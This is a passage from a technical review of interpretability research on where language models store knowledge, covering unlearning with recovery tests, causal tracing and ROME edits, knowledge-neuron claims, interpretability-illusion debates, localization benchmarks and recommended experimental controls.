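Researchers start with a forget set of prompts and answers to remove, and a retain set of knowledge to keep. They score the model's layers, neurons or individual weights by how much each seems to contribute to the answers in the forget set. They then freeze everything except the top-scoring components, such as the top 10%, and train those to make the answers less likely without losing the knowledge in the retain set.

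The basic tests measure forgetting and retention, which usually trade off. Recovery tests then measure whether the knowledge comes back, for example when the model is asked in another format or briefly retrained on related data.

Recovery tests are needed because two edited models can give the same answers when only one has lost the fact. Suppose an answer's score is $a + b$, and training stored the fact as $a = 5$ and left $b = 0$. Setting $a$ to 0 removes the fact. Setting $b$ to −5 also brings the score to 0, but the fact is still there in $a$, and if later training moves $b$ to −1, the score rises to 4. Editing the right location could therefore matter for lasting removal even if it makes no difference to the model's immediate answers.

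### Planting information and deleting neurons

Researchers using causal tracing have no independent record of where a model stores a fact, so they can't check whether a trace is correct. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, created such a record by planting information in weights they had chosen. They took 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and used models trained on older text. For each sentence, they trained a fresh copy of the model until it had memorised the sentence, updating only a random 1% or 0.1% of the value vectors in its MLP layers. Each value vector belongs to one neuron, so they knew which neurons a localization method should find.

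Their other benchmark uses passages that models had memorised in pretraining, 505 for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL. It has no ground truth for which neurons store a passage, so they switched off the neurons that a method picked for one passage and measured how well the model could still recite that passage and the others. They chose this over gradient-based editing, which can succeed even in a badly chosen place, because switching neurons off leaves little freedom to compensate.

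The table gives results for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. In the first column, 1% of neurons stored the sentence, and each method could select 1%. For the other two columns, the researchers deleted 0.5% of the neurons in every layer except the lowest.

| Method | Planted neurons found (%) | Accuracy lost on target passage (points) | Accuracy lost on other passages (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
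| Hard Concrete | 36.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 39.9 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 12.8 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 7.9 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Every method did far better than chance. Hard Concrete and Slimming, which come from research on shrinking networks, did best. They search for a small set of neurons sufficient for the model to reproduce the passage, so they evaluate neurons together instead of one at a time. The two benchmarks ranked the methods in roughly the same order, although activations beat integrated gradients in both Pythia models when only 0.1% of the neurons held the sentence.

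None of the methods found neurons specific to one passage. In GPT-2 XL, deleting the neurons for one postal address also damaged the model's memory of other addresses. This could be an error in the localization, or the model may use the same neurons for related passages, in which case no method could separate them. Memory was also spread across layers. Deleting a few neurons in every layer erased more of a passage than deleting the same number in one layer, except in layer 1, where deletion damaged the other passages too.

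Chang and colleagues didn't test causal tracing, and reciting a passage word for word is different from knowing a fact. They also note that some of the weights they trained may not have contributed to the memory, which would make the recall figures too low. Still, the results count against the idea that localization fails because memories aren't stored in any particular part of the model.

### Attributed parameters against random ones

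Finding the right neurons helps with unlearning only if training those neurons works better than training others. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (2025), using TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo2-7B-Instruct had to forget 10% of the set. The researchers scored the models' value vectors with three localization methods and trained only the top-scoring 10% of vectors, using an objective that treats the answers to forget as bad examples. For comparison, they also trained a random 10% of vectors.

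Their main measure is based on extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete once it has been given the start. If the model needs the first three of ten tokens before it gets the rest right, the extraction strength is about 0.7. They blended the original and unlearned weights in 21 proportions, measured forgetting and retention for each blend, and took the area under the resulting curve. A larger area means a better trade-off between the two. They also recorded TOFU's own forgetting score, which is better the closer it is to zero, at the point where the model had lost 5% of its general usefulness.

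| Vectors trained | Trade-off, Llama | Trade-off, OLMo | Forgetting score, Llama | Forgetting score, OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | 0.582 | −14.87 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | 0.542 | −16.84 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | 0.508 | −15.97 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | 0.517 | −16.61 | −15.17 |

Random vectors did best on every measure. In follow-up tests on Llama, WAGLE did slightly better on the trade-off in two of three variations, by 0.005 each time, but worse on the forgetting score in all three.

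These methods may have picked the wrong vectors. Activations was the weakest method in most of the planted-information tests, and Lee and colleagues didn't try Hard Concrete. To rule out this explanation, they trained a model on the retain set, chose a random 10% of its value vectors, and taught it the forget set by updating only those. They then made the model unlearn the forget set twice, once by training the vectors that held it and once by training a different random 10%.

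Targeting the correct vectors worked almost no differently from targeting random ones. Across four unlearning objectives, two models and two measures, the correct vectors did better in nine of 16 comparisons and the random ones in seven. No difference was close to statistically significant (all p > 0.3). With only five runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but the average trade-off scores never differed by more than 0.007.

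Lee and colleagues also trained each set of vectors to reproduce the MLP outputs of the model that had never learned the forget set. The random vectors did this about as well as the correct ones, which fits the idea that edits work by overriding what other layers add. But they tested only whether the model had forgotten, not whether retraining would bring the knowledge back. In the example of $a$ and $b$, both ways of reaching zero would score the same on their measures.

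They also caution that knowledge confined to 10% of the vectors may behave differently from knowledge learned by training the whole model.

### Fact-lookup layers against output tracing

Guo, Syed and colleagues did use recovery tests in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) and came to a more favourable view of localization. They argue that the problem lies with methods such as causal tracing, which score a component by its effect on the model's output. Those methods may give higher scores to components that turn knowledge into an answer. If unlearning changes only those components, the knowledge remains and the model can retrieve it another way.

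They instead searched for the layers that look up the fact. For 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football, they trained simple classifiers to read the athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. The classifiers' accuracy rose sharply over layers 2–7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2–8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they chose the MLP layers in those ranges. CounterFact has too many possible answers for such classifiers, so for that dataset they first found the components that write the answer directly, then chose the MLP layers that contributed most to the answer through those components.

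They fine-tuned the chosen components and compared the results with those from fine-tuning components chosen by tracing, random components, all MLP layers and the whole model. The next table shows the results of making models forget every basketball player. The first two columns give accuracy on these players, where lower is better.

| Components trained | Original prompt (%) | Multiple choice (%) | Other athletes (%) | General knowledge test (%) |
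|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup layers | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| All MLP layers | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |
| Random | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |

Edits located with attribution patching, a fast approximation of causal tracing, appeared to work perfectly on the original prompt, but the model still picked the right sport in 77% of multiple-choice questions. Training the fact-lookup layers instead reduced this to 11%.

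The advantage over training the whole model is much smaller. If the model chose among four sports, guessing would give 25%, so scores of 11% and 19.6% may both mean only that it has learned to avoid "basketball". The random components are a poor control here because training them failed to make the model forget even on the original prompt. Guo and colleagues trained them with the learning rates they had tuned for causal tracing, which may not have suited the random components.

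In the editing experiments, the model was edited to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, then retrained on the true sports of half of them and tested on the other half. Up to 63% of the original answers came back when causal tracing had determined where to edit, compared with about 20% when the edits targeted the fact-lookup layers. But according to an appendix, editing the whole model, all MLP layers or random components was competitive with editing the fact-lookup layers on this test. So there is good evidence that causal tracing led to fragile removal, but only weak evidence that finding the fact-lookup layers made removal more durable than not localizing.

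The multiple-choice results for the edits are stronger. In the athlete tests, editing the fact-lookup layers beat both editing the layers picked by causal tracing and training the whole model by more than 40% at producing the new sport. It also did best on CounterFact's multiple-choice questions.

Guo and colleagues also trained classifiers to read the original sport from the edited models. After tracing-based edits, the classifiers could still identify it almost perfectly from the early layers. This is partly due to the design, because an edit confined to late layers can't change the activations in earlier ones, and in Gemma-7B causal tracing had mostly picked late MLP layers.

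Guo and colleagues chose one set of layers for each dataset and model rather than for each fact, so their results don't contradict the 2023 finding about individual facts. The fact-lookup layers are also roughly the early-to-middle layers that editors use by default, so a fixed block of early MLP layers, chosen without studying the model, would have been a useful extra baseline.

### A known location and a recovery test

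In *LACUNA* (July 2026), Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues combined planted information with a recovery test. They trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. The task was then to remove three of the groups' details from the models.

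One score measured whether each unlearning method mostly changed the weights that held the forgotten details, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best ordinary method was SimNPO, which doesn't localize, and it scored 0.515. A method that was given the correct location scored 0.915. It also made the model forget the most. The model could then predict 1.6% of the tokens in the forgotten addresses, compared with 17.7% for SimNPO, 36.8% for MemFlex and 63.2% for AlphaEdit.

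After retraining on other people's details, models unlearned with AlphaEdit or MemFlex output many of the forgotten addresses, while the model unlearned at the correct location output the fewest. That fits the idea that location matters for lasting removal. However, the advantage depended on the type of data. SimNPO was just as resistant for phone and driver's licence numbers, and in the larger model MemFlex leaked no phone numbers.

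The low precision scores are weak evidence of whether existing methods find the right layers in ordinary models. Boglioni and colleagues scattered the details at random over nearly the whole network, so no choice of layers could match the true location. For AlphaEdit, they followed Fang and colleagues in editing early-to-middle layers and didn't run causal tracing.

The comparison also lacks the control that Lee and colleagues used. The method with the correct location had a different training objective from SimNPO, and it could change only a small share of the weights. Either difference might have made its unlearning more durable. One could isolate the effect of the location by running the same objective on a random set of weights of the same size and then applying the same recovery test.

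### Why the studies disagree

Lee and colleagues and Guo and colleagues probably disagree mainly because they used different tests. Lee and colleagues measured the balance between forgetting and retention. Guo and colleagues found little difference between localization methods on the equivalent basic tests for their edits, but large differences when they changed the question format. If Guo and colleagues had run only the basic tests, they might well have agreed with Lee and colleagues that the location hardly matters.

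The localization method also matters, because causal tracing and fact lookup were compared on the same data, models and recovery tests. But Lee and colleagues' planted experiment didn't depend on a localization method, so a better one couldn't have changed its result.

The two studies also compared locations at different scales. Lee and colleagues drew both the correct and the random vectors from the whole model, so both sets could act at every depth. Guo and colleagues mostly compared sets of layers. Perhaps the depth of the change affects how thorough the removal is, while the exact neurons at that depth hardly matter. This would also fit the 2023 result.

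The effect of the kind of knowledge is harder to assess because none of these studies varied only that. Models learned about TOFU's fictional authors in fine-tuning, whereas the athletes' sports came from pretraining. But the kind of knowledge clearly affects whether a recovery test can reveal a difference. On CounterFact, retraining brought back no more than 7% of the original answers wherever Guo and colleagues had made the edits, so the test couldn't separate good locations from bad ones.

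*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) suggests that localization beats random choice mainly for factual knowledge, because the MLP circuits involved stay in place during further training. It tests this by comparing unlearning biology knowledge with unlearning induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. The kind of task might therefore explain why localization helps in some cases and not others, but it can't explain the disagreement between the two studies, since both removed facts and trained MLP weights.

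### How newer unlearning methods choose where to act

New methods still select layers, but some no longer assume that knowledge is confined to a small part of the model. *FIT to Forget* (2026) argues that a narrow target is reasonable for changing an isolated fact, where recovery isn't the main concern, but that unlearning has to cover every layer that might hold the knowledge. Its method ranks the layers and updates both attention and MLP weights in the highest-ranked ones. *KUDA* (2026) updates only MLP layers, which it chooses with a sliding-window search.

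*Where Identity Lives* (2026), which studies how to remove people's identities from models that handle images and text, cites the 2023 result as a reason not to rely on tracing alone. It adds weight transplantation, which tests parameters instead of activations, and an analysis of interference. It reports that the layers chosen this way are important for removing an identity selectively without a retain set. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) asks whether the choice of parameters should change during unlearning, which localization done beforehand does not account for.

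Knowledge could also be hard to remove for reasons other than its location. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, using the same data and three unlearning algorithms throughout. Models that represented the forgotten and retained knowledge more separately had better trade-offs with all three algorithms. If two facts share the same weights, as the addresses in GPT-2 XL may, even knowing exactly where they are stored would not let an editor remove one without affecting the other.

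## What a successful edit shows about where a behaviour is stored

Editing and unlearning studies test whether knowing a location helps someone change a model. Many interpretability researchers reason in the opposite direction. They edit a location that might be responsible for a behaviour and, if the behaviour changes as expected, take this as evidence that they chose the right location. Meng and colleagues partly reasoned this way when they took ROME's success in the middle layers as support for their account of where GPT-2 XL stores facts.

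Hase and colleagues point out that a successful edit at one location doesn't show whether edits work better where the localization score is higher, whether the location is necessary for the change, or whether it is the best place to make it. Suppose tracing points to layer 6, and an edit there changes the model's output for the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris. Researchers would still have to test whether facts with higher localization scores at layer 6 are easier to edit there, and make the same edit at other layers to find out whether layer 6 is necessary or best.

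Causal tracing was a poor guide to where to edit GPT-J. In the 2023 regressions, tracing scores had almost no relation to edit success. ROME worked at nearly every layer, and a fixed early-to-middle layer was a better choice than the layer with the strongest trace.

A successful edit is strong evidence that a layer stores a fact only if the same edit would rarely succeed at a layer that doesn't. Suppose an edit works 99% of the time at a layer that stores the fact and 96% of the time at one that doesn't (figures chosen to resemble ROME's average scores in GPT-J). A researcher who starts out 50% confident that a layer stores the fact should be only 50.8% confident after a success. A failure would be more informative, lowering that confidence to 20%. Most papers that validate a location by editing it report only the success rate there, but this calculation also needs the success rate at layers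 that don't store the fact.

### Random heads that work as well as chosen ones

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, measured the other half for truthfulness. They began with inference-time intervention, an existing method that makes a model more truthful by adding vectors to the outputs of a few attention heads. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads (32 in each of 32 layers), and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions.

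The method trains a probe, a simple classifier, on each head's output to predict whether the model has just read a truthful or a false answer. The 16 heads with the most accurate probes become the candidate location. The method then adds a vector to each of these heads, equal to the head's average output on truthful answers minus its average output on false ones, scaled by a chosen strength. Wang and Veitch scored the edited model's answers by multiplying average truthfulness by average informativeness, so that a model can't score well by avoiding the question.

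They then gave 16 random sets of 16 heads the same treatment. The chosen heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and the random sets often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. By the usual standard, this would be good evidence that the chosen heads are special, since it includes a random control.

But the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to build the vectors. If a head's probe is inaccurate, its vector is probably mostly noise, and the edit may fail there even though a better vector would have worked. Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each location.

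They did this by training. For a question $x$ with a truthful answer $y^+$ and a false answer $y^-$, their objective (IPO, a method for training models on pairs of better and worse answers) pushes the following quantity towards zero:

$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)\,/\,\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}{\pi(y^-\mid x)\,/\,\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

Here $\pi$ is the edited model's probability and $\pi_0$ is the original model's. The logarithm measures how far the edit has shifted the odds towards the truthful answer, and $\tau$ sets the target for that shift. The tested values of $\tau$ ranged from 0.1, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 148, to 0.5, which corresponds to multiplying them by about 2.7.

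To confine the training to particular heads, they limited the form of the edit. In each layer, every head $h$ writes to the residual stream through its own matrix $W_h$. The edit adds

$$\langle a, o\rangle \sum_{h\in S} W_h b_h$$

where $S$ is the set of heads they allow themselves to edit, $o$ is the combined output of all the heads in the layer, and $a$ and $b_h$ are learned. The vectors $b_h$ set the direction of the push, and the product $\langle a,o\rangle$ sets its strength at each token. The simpler method also adds a vector at each head, but takes it directly from the averages and keeps the strength fixed.

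When Wang and Veitch allowed the edit to use every head, the model's answers became nearly as truthful and informative as the scoring allows, far better than with the simple vectors. Limiting the edit to the 16 chosen heads gave about the same result, and in many cases limiting it to 16 random heads did too. These same random sets had barely worked with the simple vectors.

Editing sixteen heads might leave enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour, so they also picked 24 single heads at random and optimised an edit for each. Five of these edits matched training across the whole model, and none of those five heads had high probe accuracy. So even a very small edit that works almost perfectly doesn't identify a unique location.

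### How far the result reaches

Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful local edit provides little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour. They also say that localization clearly fails in their case, but this is a separate claim with less support. The training used 6,560 pairs of answers, which could have taught the model a new habit instead of bringing out one it already had. If so, success at random heads shows that a small update almost anywhere can install truthful answering, but it is little evidence of where the unedited model represents truth, or whether it does so in one place.

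This objection doesn't refute their main conclusion. If optimised edits can install a behaviour nearly anywhere, a successful edit can't show where the behaviour was stored before.

The case is weaker against edits with less freedom, such as Chang and colleagues' switching off of neurons. The simple truthfulness vectors are also fairly restricted, and with them the chosen heads did outperform the random ones. Wang and Veitch attribute this to poor vectors at the random heads. That is plausible, but the success of a better edit at those heads doesn't explain why the simple one failed. One could test their explanation by choosing the heads on one set of questions and computing the vectors on another, or by giving the random heads vectors of comparable quality.

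The single-head edits may also be less local than they sound. As Wang and Veitch describe the procedure, only $b$ has to be zero outside the chosen heads. The strength $\langle a,o\rangle$ can still depend on all 32 heads in the layer, so an edit that changes one head's output may use information from the others. Restricting $a$ in the same way would be an easy and useful follow-up.

Only five of the 24 single heads tested matched full training. If the sample is representative, roughly 200 of the 1,024 heads would match it, though with so few tested the number could be anywhere from about 70 to 430. That is far too many to claim that any one head is unique, but single-head edits succeed less consistently across heads than ROME does across layers.

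The probed heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, where the score depends on the probabilities of fixed answers and not on what the model writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might matter for what the model "knows" even if they aren't special for controlling its answers, but they don't regard the difference as rigorous evidence.

Finally, this is one behaviour in one 7-billion-parameter model, and results about location can differ greatly between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models. One method, function vectors, sums the average outputs of a few attention heads and inserts the result into the model so that the model performs a task, such as naming capitals, without being shown examples. The original function-vector study found that in GPT-J the benefit levelled off after about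 ten heads, which suggested that a handful of heads are responsible for the task.

In Mistral-7B v0.3, the vector for naming capitals had no effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the total. Across all models, translation out of English usually needed more heads than translation into English. Even with the best settings for each case, function vectors reached 90% of the accuracy the model gets from five worked examples in only 52% of model-task combinations. Random heads might likewise do worse in another model than they did in Alpaca-7B.

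### One search finds neurons for facts and for grammar

Some researchers have made much more specific claims about location, such as that two to five "knowledge neurons" in the MLP layers hold a given fact. Their evidence was that setting those neurons to zero made the fact less probable. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran the same kind of search on the agreement between words like "this" or "those" and the noun that follows, which is a matter of grammar rather than fact.

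In BERT, a model that fills in missing words, the search found one neuron for the singular and one for the plural. It found the singular neuron for 93% of the nouns paired with "this" and 75% of those paired with "that", and the plural neuron every time for "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including words that were not used in the search, such as "two" and "several".

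But the edit also made "scattered" less likely, and that word can go with a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", though it is more common with plurals. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

Suppressing the neurons changed at most 5.2% of the model's preferences between the right form and the wrong one. Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests on facts, in which editing knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

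The grammar result shows that a drop in probability is a weak test of storage. It doesn't show that the search is faulty, because BERT may really have a neuron that helps with plurals. But the suppression test can't distinguish whether the neurons hold only a small part of what the model uses or whether other components make up for their loss, as they did in McGrath and colleagues' experiments on self-repair.

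Niu and colleagues go further and argue that MLP layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Part of their evidence is that after a ROME edit made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They argue that a real change of knowledge would carry over to the synonym. But ROME's key depends on the wording of the subject, so "tooth pain" may not trigger the edit. The failure is good evidence that the edit was narrow, but weaker evidence about how the model stored the original fact.

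Hase and colleagues take the 2023 result to suggest that understanding a model's mechanisms better may not always help anyone change its behaviour. Niu and colleagues disagree, arguing that the understanding so far has been too narrow because it has concentrated on MLP layers, and that a fuller account, including attention, should help. Guo and colleagues' results offer some support for this view, since unlearning was more robust when they chose layers by studying how models look up facts than when they used causal tracing.

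### Edits that work through an unused pathway

An edit can also succeed by using a part of the network that ordinarily does nothing for the task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values, and combines them into an output:

$$h = (x,\;0,\;x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

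Only the third value affects the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect, and the second could have an effect but is always zero.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and tries to make it behave as if the input were 5. Replacing $h_3$ with its value from the run on 5 does this. Replacing only the part of $h$ that lies along the direction $(1,1,0)$ also works. The hidden values change from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output is $2\cdot 2+1=5$. This intervention uses the variation in $h_1$ to make $h_2$ nonzero. Judged only by the output, the direction $(1,1,0)$ appears to be where the network stores its input, although neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$ contributes to the output in an ordinary run.

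MLP layers have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 Small, the second matrix of an MLP layer turns 3,072 values into 768, so at least three quarters of its input dimensions have no effect on its output. Makelov and colleagues looked for such a case in a task where the model has to finish a sentence with the right name. For example, if a text says that Mary and John went to a store and continues "John gave a bottle of milk to", the right name is "Mary". Earlier work had found that MLP layer 8 contributes little to this task.

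Makelov and colleagues searched that layer and the residual stream just after it with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that changes the answer when its value is swapped between prompts. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% removes the preference on average, and how often the answer flipped. The "disconnected part" of a direction is the part that can't affect later computation. For the residual stream, they approximated this part using three attention heads that are important for the task.

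| What they swapped | Preference removed (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8.0 | 0.0 |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Swapping one direction in the MLP layer had a larger effect than swapping the whole layer, and most of that effect depended on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. The residual stream direction had neither problem. Makelov and colleagues also found a working direction after replacing the MLP weights with random numbers, so the original MLP direction probably doesn't reflect something the layer had learned.

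They connect this to the 2023 result. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they found that a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to intervening along a single direction in the MLP layer's activations. One part of that direction pushes the model towards the new answer. The other part has no effect through the original weights, but helps the intervention respond to the right inputs. When they removed this second part, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. An edit like this doesn't need the layer to have stored the fact, which gives the overriding explanation a concrete mechanism. ROME usually edits layer 18 in this model, which is below the layers where they found the close match, so we know less about whether edits at layer 18 work the same way.

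Makelov and colleagues don't count this against ROME as an editing method, because an edit is supposed to change the model. They think the mistake is concluding from a successful edit that the layer already stored the fact before the edit.

### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues call these cases interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, object to that label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that the cases are simply facts about how networks represent information, and that the test for an illusion also rejects correct explanations.

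Their example is the same small network, in which everyone agrees that $h_3$ carries the signal. But the direction $(0,0,1)$ also has a disconnected part, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, because a change in $h_3$ can cancel a change in $h_2$. Removing that part and repeating the swap from 1 to 5 gives an output of only 1.8, so the test would classify the correct direction as an illusion too.

Wu and colleagues also question the size of the effect in GPT-2 Small. The direction in the MLP layer removed 46.7% of the preference but flipped only 4.2% of answers, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything relevant. They point out that moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing about half of the preference without changing any answer. They also object to the experiments on facts, because Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts.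 Such a direction may just return the answer it was trained to return.

The small-network argument is correct, so losing the effect when the disconnected part is removed can't prove an illusion by itself. But Makelov and colleagues have other evidence of an illusion, since swapping the whole MLP layer didn't help and the search also succeeded with random weights. They also argue that several components usually share a task, so a component that removes nearly half of the preference matters even if it rarely flips the answer alone.

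Neither objection about measurement does much to justify inferring where a fact is stored from a successful edit. ROME edits almost always change the model's answer, and researchers have used this kind of edit, fitted to a single fact, as evidence that a layer stores that fact. If such an edit can succeed by making the model return the answer the edit was trained to produce, that is another reason not to treat its success as evidence of where the fact is stored.

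### Three meanings of "localized"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "localized", which can mean at least three things when applied to knowledge in a model. Each needs its own evidence.

Representational localization means that one can read the knowledge from a small part of the model. For example, Wang and Veitch's probes could distinguish truthful from false answers using the output of a single head. A good probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it, and other parts may contain it too.

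Causal localization means that intervening on a small part of the model's activity changes the behaviour in a specified way, as in Meng and colleagues' causal tracing. Anyone who claims it has to specify whether that part is sufficient for the behaviour, necessary for it, or both.

Editable localization means that changing the weights in a limited region can change one piece of knowledge without changing the rest. ROME's edits at one layer of GPT-J are an example. A claim that the region is special also needs evidence that the same kind of update works less well elsewhere.

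Most conflicts in this literature involve using evidence for one meaning of localization to draw a conclusion about another. The 2023 study compared causal with editable localization, fact by fact, and found almost no relation. Wang and Veitch compared representational localization with control of behaviour, and found that heads with accurate probes were no better places for an optimised edit. That edit changes weights but is equivalent to adding a vector to the activations, so it falls between the causal and editable meanings. Guo and colleagues came closest to comparing all three, using classifiers, tracing and edits on the same athletes. But they chose one set of layers for each dataset and model, so their results can't show whether the three agree for a particular fact.

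Localization claims are easier to compare when a few details are explicit. The table lists those details for the tracing result that led to ROME.

| What to report | Example from Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Which meaning of localization | Causal, as a test of sufficiency |
| The knowledge, and the prompts that define it | 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly |
| The units, and how one describes them | MLP outputs at the subject's last token, by layer |
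| The budget, and how one counts it | Ten adjacent layers out of 48 |
| How one measures the effect | Points of probability recovered after noise on the subject (up to 6.6 of 18.6) |

The claim is that restoring ten layers of MLP output at one token recovers, on average, about a third of the lost probability. This is much more limited than the claim that the middle MLP layers store facts.

A behaviour can be concentrated in one description of a model and spread out in another, depending on the choice of units, without either description being wrong. The direction $(1,1,0)$ in the small network is spread over two hidden values, but it could be a single value in rotated coordinates. Makelov and colleagues accept this for their small network, but in real models they prefer to keep attention heads and MLP layers separate because these often have different functions.

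### How benchmarks score localization

If every team uses its own tasks and measures, readers can't tell whether a new localization method is better than an old one. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark as a common test. It has two tracks and covers four tasks and five models.

In the circuit track, a method has to find the components that matter most for a task and the connections between them. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), entrants submit either circuits of several sizes or a score for each component, and the benchmark takes the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. Suppose two methods both reach 90% faithfulness with a tenth of the model's connections, but with a hundredth, the first reaches 40% and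 the second 10%. The first method scores higher because its small circuit includes more of the important connections. Scoring across sizes also prevents a method from winning just by selecting more of the model.

In the causal variable track, a method has to find where the model represents a given concept. Entrants submit a location and a way to translate the activations there into features. The benchmark then changes the features that represent the concept and checks whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

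Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that learn which components to keep were best at finding circuits, and that distributed alignment search (DAS) was best at finding variables. Features from sparse autoencoders, which many researchers use to break activations into interpretable parts, did no better than neurons. In the later shared task, entrants got better at finding circuits by combining methods and filtering out components whose contribution was unstable. They also improved substantially at finding variables by using nonlinear translations.

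These benchmarks are useful for comparing causal localization methods, but they don't test whether the chosen locations are good places to edit. The variable track also relies on interventions producing the expected behaviour, a kind of evidence that Makelov and colleagues question. The gains from nonlinear translations may mean that models represent these concepts nonlinearly, or that a more flexible method can produce the expected behaviour from more places. Running the same methods at random locations, or in models with some weights randomised, would help distinguish these explanations. Planted-information benchmarks avoid this problem because the experimenter knows the right location.

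### Controls for a localization claim

The most important control is to repeat the edit at other locations. Random locations show how often an edit succeeds by chance. A chosen location that is no better than random has a 1 in 20 chance of beating 19 random ones, so even a basic test needs about that many. A harder test uses rival locations, which for an MLP layer could be its neighbours, a fixed early-to-middle layer, or the layers that another localization method picks. A layer that beats random layers but not its neighbours may only be at a good depth for editing.

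A fair comparison between locations also requires tuning the edit for each one. Guo and colleagues did not do this for their random components, where they reused learning rates tuned for causal tracing. Wang and Veitch's first test put random heads at a similar disadvantage, and their results changed once they optimised the edit separately at each location.

A comparison between locations should use the same number of heads or weights, the same training data and the same number of steps at each one. Comparing ten restored layers with one, or 16 heads with one, mixes the effect of location with the effect of size. Repeating the comparison at several sizes, as the circuit track does, is better still. Da Silva and colleagues would have missed the capitals vector in Mistral-7B if they had stopped at the ten or so heads that were enough in GPT-J.

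To test a claim about individual facts, a researcher has to compare individual facts within a layer, as the 2023 study did. That comparison works only if some edits fail. If nearly all succeed, the researcher needs a stricter measure of success, such as whether the old answer returns.

Researchers should find the location with some wordings of a fact and test it with others. The neurons found with different rewordings overlap little, which suggests that a location found from one prompt may be specific to that prompt rather than to the fact. Some test wordings should change the subject's name as well as the rest of the sentence. CounterFact's rewordings keep the name, so passing them doesn't show that the edit has changed whatever the model uses when a prompt calls the subject by another name.
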